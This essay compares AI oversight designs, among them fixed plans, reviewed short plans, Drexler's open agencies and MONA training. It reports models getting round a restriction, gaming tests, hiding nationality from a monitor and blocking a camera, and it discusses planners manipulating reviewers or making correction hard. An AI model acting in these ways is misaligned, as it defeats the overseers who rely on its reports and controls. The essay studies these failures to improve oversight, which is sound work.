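OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, it spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction that had made earlier models give up. OpenAI also observed that every step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

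A system that can keep trying is more likely to get past a restriction, even if it learns nothing from its failures. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. A fixed plan containing one attempt has only that chance, but a system that can make 60 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through. A fixed plan could also list 60 attempts, but a reviewer would easily notice them.

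OpenAI responded by pausing access to the model and writing new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The sample was small and OpenAI was assessing its own product, but this approach is an alternative to the ban that lets the model keep its feedback while giving people more feedback on what the model does.

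### What the ban leaves in place

The ban doesn't change how a planner chooses between plans. A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success will still prefer to block the farm roads, and it needs no feedback to do so.

The ban also leaves feedback inside the planning process, where a program tries an idea, scores it and tries another, perhaps millions of times, before anybody sees the result. Gwern worries that search processes inside a sufficiently intelligent planner could develop dangerous strategies of their own while working out how to plan, and then carry them out. He thought this was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. The risk is greater if the planner can use the internet or run other programs while it works. Karnofsky's tool, which used a fixed set of data, would have had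 little opportunity to act on such a strategy.

People can reject a bad plan, but Gwern says their checks guarantee nothing. He cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out the one drawback people would care about, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. People also check less as they come to trust a planner. Forbidding the planner to replan doesn't help if the harm is already in the plan when people approve it, and it makes things worse if nobody else may revise the plan either.

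### How long should a plan be?

People can decide how many steps a planner may commit them to before they look at the results and ask for another plan, so a rule about replanning can fall between one plan for the whole project and continuous control.

In the one-number system with a = 1.2, where the final error must not exceed 1, shorter plans tolerate much larger initial errors. The table shows this for a 40-step job, ignoring noise. It assumes each step takes a day, people spend two days reviewing each plan before it starts, and each new plan begins from a fresh measurement.

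| Steps in each plan | Number of reviews | Initial error each plan tolerates | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.0007 | 42 days |
| 20 | 2 | 0.026 | 44 days |
| 10 | 4 | 0.16 | 48 days |
| 5 | 8 | 0.40 | 56 days |
| 1 | 40 | 0.83 | 120 days |

Going from one plan to four adds six days and makes the tolerable error about 240 times as large, while going from eight to forty adds 64 days and only doubles it. So where errors grow like this, a few reviews remove most of the need for precise prediction.

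Two days of review add little to the years it takes to build a reservoir, but they would make no sense for a trading program that acts in milliseconds. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human decisions take half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, its owners therefore gain more by removing people from the process.

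A planner can commit to a short plan and still look far ahead. The robot-arm planner missed necessary detours because it didn't look far enough ahead, so the reservoir planner should consider the whole project each month. It can draw up a rough plan for ten years, commit people only to the first month, and then draw up another. The later part of each plan then has to be accurate enough to choose a sensible direction, which takes much less accuracy than carrying it out unchanged.

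The number of steps is a crude measure, however. Digging forty test holes does little harm, while flooding the valley is a single step that nobody can undo. A review just before the flooding is more useful than several during the survey. Even with frequent reviews, the planner needs a good forecast of what the flooding will do.

### Separate bodies for planning, deciding and acting

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes that people organise the revision of plans the way large institutions already do. Several AI systems compete to propose plans, others criticize the proposals and point out the trade-offs, and people choose. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority, while separate monitors report what happens so that the plans can change. Drexler observes that people organised this way have sent spacecraft to the Moon, though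 nobody involved understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole project.

For the reservoir, three planning systems might each propose a pipeline route, and the council would pick one with help from a fourth system that looked for flaws. A contractor would get money and permission for the first two kilometres only. An inspector would report to the council on the digging and the farmers' reactions, and the council would then ask for new proposals. The project as a whole would be closed-loop, but the system that wrote the plan would have no budget and no authority over the contractor, and the council could discard its next proposal.

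Drexler thinks this avoids the usual difficulty of getting a capable system to accept correction, because "plans include plans for revising plans". A planner that expects the council to revise its work in June has less reason to see the revision as a threat to its goal. This holds as long as the planner's task is to propose the next stage well. But if its score depends on whether the original reservoir gets built, it still has a reason to propose a first stage that makes later revision difficult, for instance by having the company sign contracts it can't afford to cancel.

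The systems might also work together against the people in charge. Drexler replies that their roles set them against each other, because a critic's job is to find faults in a rival's plan, and that developers can train the systems differently and restrict communication between them. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the systems being different enough from one another. In an earlier essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler stresses that competence need not be divided along with the roles, and that large, very capable models could fill any or all of them. If copies of one model fill every role, the critics will probably share the planner's blind spots.

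Gwern is more doubtful about human overseers. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose between the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. He expects people who oversee AI to lose their skills in the same way, until they correct fewer errors than they cause. He also sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee American military drones to give approval without real scrutiny. If a council approves every proposal within a minute, the system works much like an agent that acts on its own, with a slight delay.

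Drexler and Gwern disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Drexler's essay on open agencies accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or board games. But he argues that building a factory or developing a drug already requires many skills and separate accounts of who did what, so merging everything into one system would gain little. Gwern's examples of people getting in the way mostly involve fast, repetitive work, so they give more reason to worry about a dispatcher than about a council, although reviewers can be careless on slow projects too.

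### Training on approval instead of results

Reviewing short plans restricts what a planner can do during a project, but not what it learned in training, where it may have practised long strategies that exploit weaknesses in how it was scored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to restrict the training feedback that can teach such strategies.

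In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards, including rewards that arrived many steps later. In state s, training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + V(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V is the total reward the program can expect from there. MONA replaces the second term. Training favours the action that maximises

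r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The program can therefore still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. It gets no credit for starting a clever scheme that nobody else understands, even if the scheme goes on to produce a high reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in three settings, with the same supervision for both kinds of training. In the first, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.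 The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate, thorough set.

In the second setting, a language model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The data were designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality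 on an application didn't affect its performance.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with a second box and then push in both. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data DeepMind released, that one kind of agent cheated this way in 91.5 per cent of games after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

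Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps of future reward counted when they trained agents on the grid. Agents cheated more often as the number rose. When agents needed more boxes, and so more steps, to block the camera, training could count more future steps before cheating appeared. Like plan length, this setting is hard to choose because the safe number depends on how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, which people usually don't know. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, suggested choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover.

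MONA allows replanning. An agent trained with it can observe the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can still work around obstacles. But it can't learn from experience that an incomprehensible series of actions leads to a high score. MONA leaves the agent two other powers that the ban removes, and could in principle be combined with rules about plan length.

The method also depends on the overseer's ability to predict. In one version of the loan experiment, a second, fixed model made the loan decision from each summary, and the overseer based its approval on how that decision turned out instead of on its own judgement. The agent went back to slanting its summaries. Approval therefore has to come from a forecast that doesn't use the action's real consequences. This moves much of the work of long-range prediction from the agent to the overseer, which can be a person or a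 separate model with no power to act.

MONA makes the agent less inventive. Farquhar and colleagues say it would have made it hard or impossible for AlphaGo to learn its most famous move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They prove that, under ideal conditions, MONA does at least as well as the expert whose judgement it uses, and Lindner expects it to do much better in practice because people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had. But Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and Lindner said the team had failed to produce the realistic demonstrations it wanted.

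Heath's experiments suggest that good approval may be hard to automate. He replaced the ideal overseer on the grid with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated, but it did what its designer intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the ideal overseer. It had trained for about 1,500 steps instead of about a million, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so these runs are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

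### Will the planner learn to please its reviewers?

Both alternatives bring people back into the process, so a planner can gain by predicting them. In MONA's case, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence rewards at later steps, but does have an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA also isn't meant to prevent cheating within a single step, which some models did in the programming experiment by writing a program that simply listed the expected answer to each test.

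The researcher Richard Ngo made a stronger objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. Suppose an AI is writing a book and a reader approves or rejects each paragraph. The reader foresees that the book will sell well, but not that it will be propaganda for AI. If the reader approves the first paragraph because of the expected sales, training has rewarded the first step of a long manipulative plan, even though it optimized only one step ahead.

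Lindner agreed that such a strategy could earn the highest possible approval, but he thought training was unlikely to produce it. Training improves a model through small changes, and the early steps of a manipulative scheme usually look odd or useless, so they earn less approval than ordinary good work. Filan replied that the scheme could still develop if each small step towards it happened to look slightly better than the last. They agreed that the danger comes from a reviewer who foresees the impressive result but not how it comes about. A reviewer who foresees both won't reward the scheme, and neither will one who doesn't foresee the result. Lindner couldn't think of many realistic cases, but he accepted that a prediction market, where traders bet on results, might be one. Filan suggested another, in which the AI sets up a company whose profits are easy to forecast but whose methods are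 not.

Lindner's reply is reasonable for a model that starts without any such scheme, but weaker for a planner built on a language model that already knows a lot about how to please people. MONA's experiments don't settle the matter, because the overseers were formulas or fixed language models and the agents were fairly weak.

A fixed plan has the same problem, because people have to approve it too. Its planner needs to persuade them only once, but then has to predict how everyone else will behave for the rest of the project. A planner that makes short plans meets its reviewers repeatedly, and can find out how the farmers reacted instead of guessing. For the reservoir, it would have to predict a few reviewers over a month rather than hundreds of people over years. However, those few reviewers matter more, because a planner that models them can undermine the independence of their audit.

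If developers train the planner on reviewers' approval, as in MONA, the planner learns from each verdict what reviewers like. The pressure to please them is much weaker if reviewers only accept or reject plans and developers never use those decisions in training. The council could also have a fresh copy of the planner write each month's plan, knowing the state of the project but not what the reviewers said last time. But the planner would then also fail to learn what the council wants, unless somebody wrote it into the instructions.

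Repeated review gives little protection against a scheme whose parts all look innocent. Suppose a harmful strategy needs eight short plans in a row to pass review. If each plan looks suspicious and has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, the strategy will get through about once in 390,000 attempts. If each looks innocent and has a 90 per cent chance, it will get through 43 per cent of the time. Reviewers of short plans therefore need to consider each one together with the earlier ones and judge what the series could lead to, as OpenAI's monitor does for sequences of actions.

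### Four designs compared

Another option is to keep the fixed plan but let people stop it. Suppose the company buys the ten fields for the reservoir one after another, and the strict plan requires it to keep buying even after a refusal has made the reservoir impossible. If each owner has a 90 per cent chance of signing, the company ends up with an average of 5.5 useless fields per attempt. Letting people stop the plan at the first refusal reduces that average to 2.4. The chance of getting the reservoir stays at 35 per cent, and the reduction doesn't depend on better predictions.

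| Design | Planner's run-time agency | Prediction needed | Pressure to model reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | None | The most, for the whole project | Strong until people approve the plan |
| Fixed plan that people may stop | None | As much, plus what might make people stop it | Strong, and covers the whole project |
| Short plans that people revise | Limited by how often people ask and what they accept | Much less where errors grow | Returns at every review, and is strongest if the planner trains on approval |
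| Acting agent | The most | The least for steps it can reverse | Weak without oversight, strong if overseers can stop or penalise it |

A right to stop the plan is easy to provide, and should probably accompany any fixed plan that can be safely interrupted. But a planner scored on finishing the reservoir would have a reason to keep people from using that right. It might leave the farmer most likely to refuse until last, when the company has already paid for nine fields and is reluctant to give up, even though approaching him first would limit the company's losses.

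Using short plans that people revise gives up some of the ban's protection, because the planner learns about obstacles and can propose ways round them, including ways round people who object. But it still can't act on those proposals without permission or make 60 attempts in an afternoon. The company also needs far less foresight and has less reason to study its neighbours in advance. For slow, expensive projects with attentive reviewers, this looks better than handing over a complete plan made without feedback. If the reviewers are inattentive, the planner has nearly as much freedom as an agent that acts on its own, and a fixed plan that somebody has examined properly once may be safer.

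Some jobs are too fast for either, since a van driver can't wait two days for a committee to approve a detour. One of Worley's readers pointed out that advanced manufacturing plants have used closed-loop controllers, some with neural networks, since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how far and how fast these controllers may change a setting. A courier firm could let its program reorder the stops all day but give it no other powers. The program would have constant feedback and need little foresight, and if the police stopped the van, it could only change the order of the remaining deliveries.
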